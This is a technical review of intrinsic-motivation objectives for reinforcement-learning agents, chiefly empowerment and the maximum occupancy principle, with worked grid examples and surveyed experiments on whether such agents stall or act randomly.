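# Constraints, priors and homeostatic terms in intrinsic-motivation objectives for learning agents

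## What does it mean to reward an agent for having options?

Intrinsic motivation, in machine learning, is a way of training an agent, such as a robot, simulated animal or game character, without telling it what to achieve. Its reward is calculated from its own experience, policy or model of the world. The reward might favour situations from which the agent could reach many others, varied movement, or a repertoire of distinct skills. Researchers hope that an agent trained this way will gain general competence that it can later apply to almost any task. They worry that it will instead settle in one spot or move at random indefinitely. Whether that worry is justified depends largely on which quantity the reward contains.

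### States, actions and value

All of this takes place within reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, set out the usual formal frame, the Markov decision process. At time $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$, which contains everything about the situation that bears on what happens next. It takes an action $a_t$. The environment moves to a new state with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ and returns a number, the reward $r_t$. The agent's policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means changing the policy so as to raise the expected return,

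$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now. The value of a state, $V_\pi(s)$, is the return an agent can expect if it starts there and follows $\pi$. If the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the state's value is $1/(1-0.9)=10$.

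Designers normally write a reward for a particular task, and such a reward is called extrinsic. Aubret and colleagues explain the contrast with intrinsic motivation using two students, one who does mathematics homework because it is interesting and one who does it for the grade. They also cite a stricter criterion from Oudeyer and Kaplan, under which a motivation is intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information, regardless of what the information means. By that criterion, a reward for a full battery is a borderline case, because the battery is inside the robot but someone had to know which number represented its charge.

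### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin with two heads has 0, and a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47. A fair die has $\log_2 6 = 2.58$ bits. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats, so the same die has $\ln 6 = 1.79$ nats. The literature uses both units.

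Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y),$$

where $H(X\mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, once $Y$ is known. Suppose someone rolls the die behind a screen and calls out only "odd" or "even". Three faces remain possible, the uncertainty falls from 2.58 to 1.58 bits, and the call carries 1 bit about the die. The relation is symmetric, so the die also carries 1 bit about the call. If the person behind the screen ignores the die and calls out the toss of a coin, the calls are just as unpredictable as before and carry nothing about the die at all. Empowerment relies on exactly this difference between variety and information.

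### Empowerment

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv sought a reward that would not have to be redesigned for each new agent. They started from homeostasis, the regulation by which organisms keep "essential variables" such as temperature, blood sugar and acidity near workable levels. This mechanism is general, they observed, but which variables it regulates evolved separately for each kind of organism. They drew a more universal candidate from cases such as money, rank among chimpanzees, and mobility in the board game Othello, meaning the number of moves open to a player. In each case, having more is useful even before one knows what it will be for.

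To turn this into a formula they treated the agent's body as a communication channel. The action is the signal that goes in, the later sensor reading is the signal that comes out, and the world in between may garble it. Information theory assigns every channel a capacity, the largest mutual information between input and output over all ways of choosing the input. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to what follows. For an agent that can see the whole state,

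$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a\mid s)} I(A;S'\mid s),$$

where $s$ is the current state, $A$ the action and $S'$ the next state. One can split the mutual information in two ways:

$$I(A;S'\mid s) = H(S'\mid s) - H(S'\mid A,s) = H(A\mid s) - H(A\mid S',s).$$

On the outcome side, $H(S'\mid s)$ is large when many different next states occur, and $H(S'\mid A,s)$ is the noise, meaning the uncertainty about the next state that remains once the action is known. The difference is large only if outcomes vary and the agent's choice accounts for the variation. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, calls these two ingredients variety and controllability. On the action side, $H(A\mid s)$ is large when the agent acts in many ways, and $H(A\mid S',s)$ is the uncertainty about which action it took, given only the states before and after. Actions with the same effect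 therefore count as one option, as with a hundred buttons that all ring the same bell.

The action side is also more practical, because guessing an action is usually much easier than modelling every state that might come next. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial and research agenda, explains that one can train a network $q(a\mid s,s')$ to guess the action from the states before and after it, then reward the agent with $\log q(a\mid s,s') - \log \pi(a\mid s)$. On average, this reward never exceeds the true empowerment.

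### A grid of nine cells

An agent on a 3 by 3 grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it was, and every other move succeeds. There is no noise, so $H(S'\mid A,s)=0$, and the best the agent can do is make every reachable next cell equally likely. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, show that in any discrete deterministic world empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of reachable states. From the centre the agent can reach five cells (the centre itself and its four neighbours), which gives $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. It can reach four cells from an edge cell, which gives 2 bits, and three from a corner, which gives 1.58 bits.

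If a faulty machine in the centre ignores the agent's action and moves the agent to one of those five cells at random, the variety $H(S'\mid s)$ is still 2.32 bits. But $H(S'\mid A,s)$ is also 2.32 bits, so empowerment drops to 0. Empowerment is also 0 in a cell full of glue, where the agent stays put whatever it does, because the next state never varies. Klyubin and colleagues similarly suggested modelling a dead agent as one whose actions all have the same effect. An absorbing state (one that the agent cannot leave) therefore has no empowerment, so an agent that seeks empowerment has a reason to stay alive.

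Because empowerment is defined as a maximum over action distributions, the corner's empowerment is 1.58 bits whatever the agent actually does there. An agent that picks evenly among its five actions will stay in the corner three times in five, since two moves hit walls, and the mutual information it achieves is 1.37 bits. To reach 1.58, it would have to make the three outcomes equally likely. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) accordingly treats an agent's empowerment as a fact about the environment, "irrespective of its current policy", and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes the maximising distribution as a device for scoring a state rather than a prediction of behaviour.

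There are two different ways to turn this idea into a reward, and the literature has often conflated them. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) distinguish potential empowerment, the most control an agent could have from a state, from effective empowerment, the mutual information that a given policy actually produces. They illustrate the difference with a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent rewarded for potential empowerment climbs to the top, where the most routes begin, while one rewarded for effective empowerment follows the routes, taking a different one for each setting of an internal code. Rewarding effective empowerment gives no credit for unused options, which matters a great deal for whether an agent comes to a standstill.

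### Looking more than one step ahead

One step is not much foresight. The $n$-step version replaces the single action with a sequence:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_0,\dots,a_{n-1}\mid s)} I(A_0,\dots,A_{n-1};\,S_n\mid s).$$

Belikov gives a small example of why this can matter. An agent picks 0 or 1 twice. The screen shows 0 after the first choice, and after the second it shows 1 if the two choices differed and 0 if they matched. If the first choice is a coin flip that the agent then forgets, neither choice on its own carries any information about the screen that follows. The one-step scores therefore add up to 0, even though the two choices together carry 1 bit about the second screen.

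On an unbounded grid with the same five actions, Klyubin and colleagues worked out $\log_2(2n^2+2n+1)$ bits for $n$ steps. The small grid runs out of room much sooner:

| Start cell | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 2.32 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Edge | 2.00 | 2.81 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Corner | 1.58 | 2.58 | 3.00 | 3.17 |

*Empowerment in bits; 3.17 is $\log_2 9$, the whole grid.*

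With four steps, an agent can reach every cell from any other, so all nine score the same and rewarding the agent for empowerment gives it no reason to prefer one to another. The choice of horizon $n$ therefore matters. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes the horizon as the measure's foresight, since the measure reflects only features of the world that the agent could reach within $n$ steps. Empowerment jumps when a movable object comes into range.

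The original 2005 experiments, which were calculations on grids rather than tests of trained agents, show such a jump. An agent with five steps on open ground has 5.93 bits. This falls to as little as 5.86 beside a box that it cannot move, because the box blocks paths. If the agent can push the box, the figure near it rises to as much as 7.79, because the agent then controls the box's position as well as its own. If the agent can push the box but not sense it, the figure is 5.93 everywhere, because the measure counts only control that the agent can perceive.

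The same authors found that cells with high ten-step empowerment in a 10 by 10 maze tended to have a short average distance to the other cells. For two decades, the link between empowerment and central places rested on examples like this. Ji and colleagues have now proved a version of the link for a closed-loop form of empowerment, in which the agent can react along the way. They show that states with high potential empowerment lie at the centre of what the agent can reach, using an information-theoretic measure of distance. When there are finitely many states and rewards favour no direction in advance, potential empowerment also gives a lower bound on how well the agent can adapt to a reward it learns about later. They also show that this guarantee fails for continuous states, where a state can have unlimited empowerment and be almost useless for a new task.

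Most of this work is open-loop: the agent fixes the whole sequence of actions before it begins. With five actions, the number of possible sequences grows from 3,125 over five steps to nearly ten million over ten. Counting the endpoints is not enough in a noisy world. A two-position lever that ends up in the chosen position 90% of the time is worth 0.53 bits instead of 1. For less symmetrical cases, researchers use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with equal probability on every sequence, measures how far the outcomes of each differ from the average outcome, shifts probability towards the more distinctive sequences, and repeats until the total number of bits stops changing.

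### The neighbouring objectives

Several other objectives are related to empowerment. The maximum occupancy principle, from *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), rewards the entropy of the agent's future path through actions and states, without requiring the agent to control the outcome. Active inference has the agent minimise expected free energy, which combines distance from preferred outcomes with expected uncertainty. Surprise minimisation rewards observations that the agent's model predicts well. Salge and colleagues remarked that homeokinesis, a similar older method, tends to put agents in stable, easily predictable surroundings. Skill discovery trains one policy to produce many behaviours, each selected by a code, and rewards it when an observer could infer the code from the states visited.

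### Telling standstill from randomness

"It just sits there" and "it moves at random" are impressions, and the papers do not always measure them in the same way. The three main measures are state coverage, policy entropy and survival time. State coverage is the share of reachable states that the agent visits in a given time or, for a finer measure, the entropy of its distribution of visits across states. Policy entropy is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in each state. Survival time is the number of steps before the agent enters an absorbing state.

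None of them is enough alone, as a few imaginary agents on the 3 by 3 grid make plain:

| Behaviour | Entropy of visits | Policy entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Stands in the centre | 0 | 0 |
| Shuttles between two cells | 1 | 0 |
| Circles the eight outer cells | 3 | 0 |
| Picks among five actions at random | 3.17 | 2.32 |

*Long-run values in bits.*

An agent is at a standstill when it has low coverage although other states are within reach, so the shuttling agent counts as much as the motionless one. Low policy entropy doesn't indicate standstill, because the agent that circles the rim is perfectly predictable and covers nearly everything. The random agent has the best coverage in the table, so high coverage isn't evidence of purpose.

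Adding danger to the environment helps reveal whether an agent is acting at random. If one corner is lethal, an agent that starts in the centre and moves at random survives about 27 steps on average, while one that stands still survives indefinitely. Random behaviour means policy entropy near its maximum in every state and a similarly short survival time. Structured behaviour would mean covering much of the environment while surviving for a long time, and choosing among fewer actions where mistakes are dangerous and more where they are safe.

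*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) reports a larger version of this comparison, using agents with an energy supply on a 5 by 5 grid with food in two opposite corners. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tuned an active inference agent until its policy entropy and lifespan were close to those of a maximum occupancy agent. The maximum occupancy agent still travelled between the two food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, against 3.8 for the active inference agent. This difference was visible only in a record of where the agents went, so it would be unwise to accept a claim about boredom or exploration from a study that reports policy entropy alone.

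### Constraints, priors and bodily needs

When an intrinsic reward alone produces behavior that designers don't want, they can add to it. The three kinds of additions differ mainly in what the agent may give up to get more intrinsic reward.

A constraint is a condition that the behaviour must satisfy. For example, the agent may maximise its intrinsic return subject to never entering the lethal corner, and no amount of empowerment elsewhere permits an exception. Some constraints are needed just to keep the objective finite. Belikov points out that when actions are continuous, such as the force of a motor, an agent can raise its mutual information without limit by pushing harder, so the designer has to cap the range.

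A prior preference is a probability distribution, fixed in advance, over the outcomes the agent is built to seek. An outcome $o$ carries a penalty of $-\log_2 P(o)$ bits. If the designer gives the lethal corner a probability of 1 in 1,024, the penalty for stepping into it is 10 bits. That is large on this grid, but an agent that stood to gain 11 bits would still step in. The distribution can be very simple. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote gave their active inference agent equal preference for every state except those with zero energy, which got a low probability.

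A homeostatic term rewards an agent for keeping an internal variable near a set point. Its simplest form is a penalty $-k(e-e^*)^2$ on the gap between the energy level $e$ and its target $e^*$. This makes the reward depend on the agent's condition. A charging point is worth a detour when the battery is low and worth nothing when it is full, whereas a preference over positions alone would give that location the same value at all times.

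Constraints, priors and homeostatic terms overlap. Taking the logarithm of a bell-shaped prior over energy levels, centred on $e^*$, gives exactly the squared penalty on distance from $e^*$, and Kiefer describes prior preferences in active inference as a model of homeostatic set points. The maximum occupancy agent has no preferences or energy target in its objective, yet Kiefer argues that its apparently goal-directed behaviour depends on an implicit survival constraint. In the food experiment, this constraint enters through the states where the agent has no energy left. The agent can only stay where it is in these states, so Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set their value to zero, and any path that leads to one loses all the entropy the agent might have gained later. This gives the agent a reason to eat, even though its objective doesn't reward eating directly.

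## Does an agent that only maximises empowerment come to a standstill?

Empowerment gives every state a score, but a designer also needs a rule for choosing actions from those scores, and most studies use the simplest one. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as an agent that climbs its empowerment landscape until it reaches a local maximum. An agent that follows the rule exactly will come to a standstill there if the state scores higher than all its neighbours and the agent can stay in it. The experiments are interesting mainly because they show how long the climb can last and how a shrinking energy supply, a pole that keeps tipping or errors in the empowerment estimate can keep an agent from resting at the top.

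### The greedy rule, step by step

Researchers call the rule greedy because it considers only the score of the very next state. On each turn the agent does the following:

1. It uses a model of the world to predict which state each available action leads to.
2. It estimates the empowerment of each of those states, by working out where it could get to from there in $n$ steps.
3. It takes the action with the highest estimate, and picks at random if several tie.
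4. It starts again from the new state.

The agent therefore looks $n$ steps ahead when it scores a state, but only one step ahead when it chooses between states.

On the 3 by 3 grid, one-step empowerment rises from the corners to the edges to the centre. An agent that starts in a corner moves to one of the two neighbouring edge cells, then to the centre. There, staying keeps it in a state with 2.32 bits of empowerment, while every move leads to a state with 2.00, so it stays. A cell's empowerment does not fall with repeated visits, so the agent makes the same choice on every later turn. It never moves to any of the four neighbouring cells, even though the centre scores highly because the agent can reach them from there.

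A longer horizon can keep the agent moving, though perhaps not as a designer would hope. With two steps, the ranking is the same and the agent still ends up in the centre. With three steps, the centre and the edges tie, so the agent drifts among those five cells and never enters a corner. With four steps, every cell ties and the agent moves at random.

| Horizon | Long-run behaviour | Entropy of visits | Policy entropy |
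|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 steps | Stays in the centre | 0 | 0 |
| 3 steps | Drifts among centre and edges | 2.29 | 1.80 |
| 4 steps or more | Random walk over all nine cells | 3.17 | 2.32 |

*Long-run values in bits, if the agent picks evenly among tied actions.*

The same objective on the same grid thus produces both of the failures people worry about. Even when it moves at random, though, the agent can still avoid death. If one corner is lethal and the horizon is four steps, all eight safe cells still score 3.17, because dying counts as one of the nine outcomes the agent could bring about, but the lethal corner scores 0. The agent therefore wanders at random over the safe cells and never enters the lethal corner, whereas a purely random walker eventually would.

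### Four rooms and a balancing pole

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) tested the greedy rule directly in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, the later version of the preprint that introduced the maximum occupancy principle. They compared their own agent with an empowerment agent and one that minimises expected free energy.

The first environment Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used was a grid of four rooms with food in one corner of each. An agent could move in eight directions or stay. Each step used one unit of energy, and an agent with none left could no longer move. The empowerment agent started in the middle of a room with 30 units of energy and scored states by their five-step empowerment, which looked far enough ahead to take other rooms into account. It went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food "ad nauseam",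 as they put it.

The middle of the room attracts the agent for the same reason as the centre of the small grid. The agent leaves when its energy runs low. With three units left, it can make only three more moves, so fewer cells are within reach and a step towards food raises its score. Once it has eaten, the middle is the best place again. The agent is never motionless for long, but it repeats this short cycle instead of entering other open rooms, so it is at a standstill in the sense relevant to this literature.

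The second environment was the cartpole, a cart on a short track with a pole hinged to the top. An episode was effectively over when the cart reached either end or the pole leaned more than 36 degrees. The agent could push hard or gently to either side, or do nothing. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues scored states by three-step empowerment. Each step held one force for ten time steps of 0.02 seconds, so the agent looked 0.6 seconds ahead. It kept the pole close to upright and corrected it continually. Its paths were highly predictable and resembled those of an agent that earned a reward of 1 for every moment it stayed alive. They varied slightly only because the agent estimated empowerment from 300 random samples. A more accurate estimate would have made the behaviour even more repetitive.

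The agent that minimised expected free energy planned 200 steps ahead instead of using the greedy rule, but it still covered only a small part of each environment. In the four rooms, its prior preference was almost equal over all states but slightly higher at the food, and it ended up occupying that one location. On the cartpole, its preference was equal over all states in which it was alive, and it avoided large angles.

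A slight bump is enough because the agent's expected penalty is an average over the actions it might take, weighted by how often it takes each. An average can't be lower than its lowest member, so the agent does best by always taking the action with the lowest penalty, and it varies its behaviour only when several actions tie exactly. Suppose the nine-cell grid has food in one cell, with a preference of 0.12 for that cell and 0.11 for each of the others. A step on the food incurs a penalty of $-\log_2 0.12 = 3.06$ bits, and a step anywhere else incurs 3.18. Over 200 steps the difference adds up to about 25 bits, and the objective has no term rewarding varied actions that could outweigh it. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also proved that when the world is deterministic, the horizon infinite and discounted, and the preference equal over all living states, this agent is equivalent to one that maximises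 survival.

The comparison warrants caution, partly because it comes from the inventors of a rival objective. Its evidence on the empowerment agent consists of videos and maps of visited states, and in the grid world that agent started in the middle of a room. All the agents also knew the rules of their world and could see its full state. This matters most for active inference, because the part of the method that seeks information has no use when the agent has nothing left to find out. Still, the later comparison by Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, with two food sources, found similarly narrow behaviour in an active inference agent.

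### Why balance points score so high

Empowerment, a measure of an agent's options, is higher when a pole is balanced on end because the pole's instability gives the agent influence over it. Near upright, gravity amplifies any lean, so a small push decides whether the pole is far to the left or far to the right half a second later. If the pole hangs from a pivot, as in the pendulum version of the problem, gravity and friction cancel the effect of the push. If the pole already leans too far to recover, every action leads to the same fallen state.

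Tiomkin and colleagues turned this intuition into a formula. They assumed that the agent's pushes are small compared with the natural forces, so that their effects on later states simply add up, and that the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped). Empowerment is then

$$\mathcal{E}(x) = \max_{\sigma_1+\sigma_2+\dots = P}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log_2\left(1+\rho_i(x)\,\sigma_i\right).$$

Here $P$ is the total effort available to the agent, $\sigma_i$ is the share it puts into pushing in direction $i$, and $\rho_i(x)$ measures how strongly a push in that direction affects the later state, relative to the noise. Only $\rho_i$ depends on where the agent is, so empowerment is high where the later state is highly sensitive to the agent's own actions.

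Take a system with one direction, a push of power 1 and sensor noise of the same size. Suppose that in an unstable spot each time step multiplies any deviation by 1.5. After five steps the effect of the push has grown 7.6 times, which gives $\rho = 7.6^2 \approx 58$, and the push carries 2.9 bits about where the system ends up. In a stable spot where each step halves any deviation, the effect shrinks to a thirty-second of its size and the push carries less than 0.001 bits. (Noise inside the system grows in the unstable spot too, which would reduce the advantage.)

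*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2010) makes the same argument in terms of life and death. In tasks where the system can fail if the agent takes the wrong action or none, failure has zero empowerment. Because the dynamics are smooth, states near failure have slightly lower empowerment than states further away, so an agent that climbs the local gradient moves towards the states that are most "alive". In the pole-balancing task, this leads the agent to balance the pole from a wide range of starting positions.

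Empowerment in continuous worlds also requires an assumption about noise. If positions are exact real numbers and nothing is random, almost every sequence of actions leads to a slightly different state, so every state gets the maximum score. Jung and colleagues therefore added a small amount of artificial noise, which can represent a sensor's limited resolution. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues did the same for the cartpole. How sharply the upright position stands out therefore depends partly on how much noise the researcher adds.

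### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

The strongest evidence against an early standstill comes from an experiment in which the agent can change its world. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) put greedy empowerment agents into a three-dimensional block world loosely modelled on *Minecraft*. The standard agent has twelve actions. It can walk in four directions, take or place a block in six, destroy the block it is carrying, or do nothing. Calculating fifteen-step empowerment would mean checking about 15 quadrillion action sequences, so Salge and colleagues drew 1,000 at random for each candidate state and counted the different positions in which the agent finished.

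The first experiment used a world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the lowest five levels. Three agents with the same objective but different bodies each took 1,000 actions in it.

The agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and used the earth to build staircases to the upper levels. The agent that could fly dug out the central column and destroyed the blocks, which were only obstacles to it, but it often left the corners standing because clearing them would have meant leaving its good position in the middle. The third agent could neither climb nor fly, and it usually stayed where it was because its score would fall if it dug down and couldn't get back up. However, the underground places it could have dug to still inflated its score while it stood still. Salge and colleagues mention an alternative measure, sustainable empowerment, which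 counts only places from which the agent can return.

In the second experiment, a stream of lava divided the world, and touching it killed the agent. Nearly all the agents promptly fetched a block, placed it over the stream and crossed. The greedy rule looks only one step ahead, but it still led them across because each stage (picking up the block, carrying it, placing it) raised the fifteen-step score a little. In the third experiment, lava spread across the ground, and no agent died in about 50 trials. Most built a small island, some sealed themselves in and dug tunnels, and some stopped the flow with a dam and a trench.

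This looks very different from sitting in the middle of a room, but the agent follows the same greedy rule and still comes to a standstill eventually. In the run that Salge and colleagues plotted, the climbing agent's score rose until about turn 700, and the agent then more or less stayed at the top of its staircase. Agents on one-block islands sometimes did nothing, though with lava on every side that may have been the best available choice. An agent in the block world runs out of improvements much later than it would in an empty room. Its state includes the arrangement of blocks as well as its position, so even in a good spot it can often make the spot better.

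### Errors in the estimate

Salge and colleagues acknowledge that part of the variety in the block world came from sampling error. They explain that an agent that calculates its score exactly has to stay idle when every move would lower that score, but random errors can make it move. Early in the lava experiment, the different actions led to states with between 55 and 65 estimated reachable positions, a range so narrow that chance could easily reorder them. When the lava came near, the gaps widened and the agents reliably took the actions that kept them alive.

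Suppose an agent in the centre of the small grid estimates the one-step empowerment of each candidate cell by trying five random actions in its model and counting the distinct results. On 37% of turns, at least one edge cell scores higher than the centre, and the agent moves away. With fifty samples per cell, the chance that an edge cell even ties with the centre is below one in ten thousand. An agent that keeps moving when its estimates are rough can therefore stop when it has enough computing power to improve them. Anyone who cites such an agent as proof that empowerment produces exploration ought to check whether it still explores when the estimates are good.

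The errors are also partly systematic. Random sampling is more likely to find a position that many sequences lead to than one that requires a single exact sequence. Suppose ten positions are within reach, but 91% of sequences end in the first and 1% in each of the others. A hundred samples will find 6.7 of the ten positions on average. The estimate therefore favours states with robust options, where the agent could still reach the same positions if something blocked one of the routes.

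### Would a far-sighted agent keep moving?

The greedy rule may be what causes the standstill, and the agent could instead maximise a discounted sum of future empowerment scores. However, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that the mutual information between a whole path of actions and a whole path of states is not the sum of the one-step values, so empowerment over a lifetime can't be split into a reward for each step. A designer can still treat the empowerment of each state as an ordinary reward, and a small example shows what that would achieve.

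Suppose an agent stands in the middle cell of a narrow room, three cells in a column, and a doorway one cell wide leads from there to a larger room. One-step empowerment is 2.00 bits in the agent's cell, 1.58 in the doorway and 2.32 in the first cell beyond it. A greedy agent never goes through, because the doorway has lower empowerment than its current cell. An agent that maximises the discounted sum of empowerment crosses for any $\gamma$ above about 0.56. At $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, staying gives $2.00/(1-0.9) = 20$, while crossing gives $1.58 + 0.9 \times 23.2 = 22.5$.

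The agent then stops in the cell beyond the doorway, which has the highest score on the map and gives a reward of 2.32 bits on every turn. Planning ahead lets the agent cross lower-scoring cells to reach better ones, so it doesn't settle in a poor one. But when the reward depends only on the state and the agent can stay in the best state, staying there is optimal however far ahead it plans.

Rewarding effective rather than potential empowerment does prevent the agent from coming to rest. An agent that always stays in the centre of the 3 by 3 grid has a potential empowerment of 2.32 bits but an effective empowerment of 0, because its next state never varies. It earns reward only if it moves unpredictably. If rewards in the distant future count almost as much as immediate ones, its best policy spends a quarter of the time in the centre, an eighth in each edge cell and a sixteenth in each corner,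 and earns about 1.94 bits per step. In a world without noise, rewarding effective empowerment is therefore similar to rewarding variety.

### Learning agents and groups

The agents discussed so far had a model of their world and no reward other than empowerment. In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) tested whether an empowerment-like bonus helps an agent that has to learn from scratch. Their grid worlds gave a single reward at the end of a task, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. They trained two networks to predict the next observation, one of which also received the agent's action as input, and gave the agent a bonus based on the difference in their errors. The bonus is large when knowing the action helps to predict what happens. For comparison, they trained one agent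 with no bonus and another with a curiosity bonus for observations that a network compressed poorly.

| Task | No bonus | Curiosity | Empowerment-inspired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms with closed doors | 6.7 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Key and locked door | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Key corridor | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

*Average time to success in millions of frames, over ten runs per agent. Massari and colleagues counted a run that never succeeded as 10 million.*

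In the three rooms, the empowerment-inspired agent learned ten times faster than the agent with no bonus, though the curiosity agent was faster still. With the locked door, the agents did not differ significantly over all ten runs. In the corridor, the advantage over no bonus was slight ($p = 0.041$), and Massari and colleagues chose the direction of their one-sided tests after looking at the training curves. They call the evidence preliminary.

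This result also bears only indirectly on standstill. The agents always had a task reward to find, and reaching it ended the episode, so none could have settled anywhere permanently. The bonus depended on the action the agent actually took, which makes it closer to effective empowerment, and it changed as the two networks learned. The result supports the claim that an empowerment-like bonus can speed up a search, but it doesn't show what an agent would do with the bonus alone. Later sections cover agents that learn with no task reward.

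Other agents can also disturb an agent that has come to rest. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula of Tiomkin and colleagues to several agents at once. Each agent treats the others' possible actions as noise in its own channel, and the calculation repeats until no agent could increase its empowerment by changing the distribution of actions it considers. Each agent then takes the action that most increases its own empowerment at the next state, assuming the others do nothing.

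Shah and colleagues tried this on two pendulums joined by a tendon. When one agent was stronger, it came to dominate the other, but agents of similar strength cooperated. They also simulated a flock of 125 agents. Flocks of this kind normally end up flying in a single direction, but this one split into two bands with opposite headings. Movement alone is weak evidence against a standstill, because standard versions of such models give every member a constant speed. The split, however, is a form of organisation that the objective did not specify.

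The pattern also depends on what the agents observe. Shah and colleagues contrast their flock with Charlesworth and Turner's 2019 flock, in which each agent tried to maximise the number of different views it might see, and the agents stayed together and aligned. Likewise, the block-world agents favoured mobility because their score counted only final positions. A score that also counted nearby blocks might have led them to build other things.

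### Is holding a balance a failure?

The cartpole agent is a success if you want a balanced pole. It found the position an engineer would have specified, even though it got no reward for doing so. Jung and colleagues compare it to a goalkeeper facing a penalty kick, who stands in the middle of the goal because he doesn't know where the ball will go.

They also computed three-step empowerment for the taxi problem, a standard exercise with 500 states in which a cab on a 5 by 5 grid has to collect a passenger and deliver them. Scores were generally high in the centre and low in the corners. But a corner's score rose when a passenger was waiting there, and the destination's score rose once the passenger was in the car, because in each case the agent could do something new. These peaks coincided with the task's subgoals, even though the calculation took no account of the task.

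So a high-empowerment state can be a good place to wait for instructions, and the guarantee that Ji and colleagues proved for worlds with finitely many states supports this. It is a much worse place to learn from. The greedy rule relies on a model that predicts where each action leads, and the agents in the four rooms, on the cartpole and in the block world all had an exact one. Salge and colleagues describe a trap for an agent with a partial model. An unexplored region looks unpredictable and therefore scores low, so the agent stays away and never discovers that it could have controlled what happens there. Jung and colleagues did use empowerment to guide exploration while the agent was still learning its model, but in tasks where the states worth finding also had high empowerment.

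## Does rewarding variety for its own sake produce random behaviour?

The maximum occupancy principle rewards varied behaviour directly, so an agent that follows it can't settle in a good spot the way a greedy empowerment agent does. Because only variety counts, the agent's best strategy in an open space with no hazards is to choose at random on every step. It behaves less randomly only where a careless choice would leave it with fewer choices later, for example when its energy is low or a predator is near. How purposeful it looks therefore depends heavily on which conditions the designer has made fatal.

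### What the agent maximises

The value of a state is the discounted sum of two entropies:

$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(\alpha H(A\mid s_t)+\beta H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\Big)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\right].$$

The first term is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, with weight $\alpha$. The second is the noise in the outcome, with weight $\beta$. Empowerment subtracts this noise, while the maximum occupancy principle either leaves it out ($\beta=0$, as in most of the experiments) or rewards it. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that a negative $\beta$ would make their objective approximate empowerment.

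On a single step the agent receives a reward of $-\alpha\ln\pi(a\mid s)-\beta\ln p(s'\mid s,a)$, so less likely events give more reward. With $\alpha=1$, the first term is $\ln 10=2.30$ nats for an action the agent takes one time in ten, and zero for an action it always takes. The word "occupancy" can mislead here, because the reward doesn't depend on where the agent has already been, and a cell gives the same reward on the thousandth visit as on the first. If the agent visits many cells, that is a by-product of acting in varied ways.

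Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that only $-k\ln p$, where $p$ is a transition's probability and $k$ is positive, satisfies three requirements: a rarer transition should count for more, the measure should change smoothly with probability, and the average occupancy of a two-step path should be the sum of the averages for its steps. The logarithm allows this sum because it turns products into sums. A path whose steps have probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, for example, has a probability of 1/8, and $\ln 8=\ln 2+\ln 4$. Because the measure adds up over steps, ordinary planning methods apply to it.

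The best achievable values satisfy a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V^*(s)=\alpha\ln\sum_a\exp\left(\frac{\beta H(S'\mid s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V^*(s')}{\alpha}\right).$$

The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to its term in that sum:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\exp\left(\frac{\beta H(S'\mid s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V^*(s')}{\alpha}\right),$$

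where $Z(s)$ is the sum itself and makes the probabilities add up to 1. This kind of rule is a softmax. Better actions become exponentially more likely, but no available action ever drops to exactly zero. To find the values, one can start with any guess, such as zero everywhere, and apply the Bellman equation repeatedly. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this always converges on the same solution and that no other policy does better. The policy depends on the two weights only through the ratio $\beta/\alpha$. In a world without noise even that ratio drops out, and the only setting left to choose is the discount factor.

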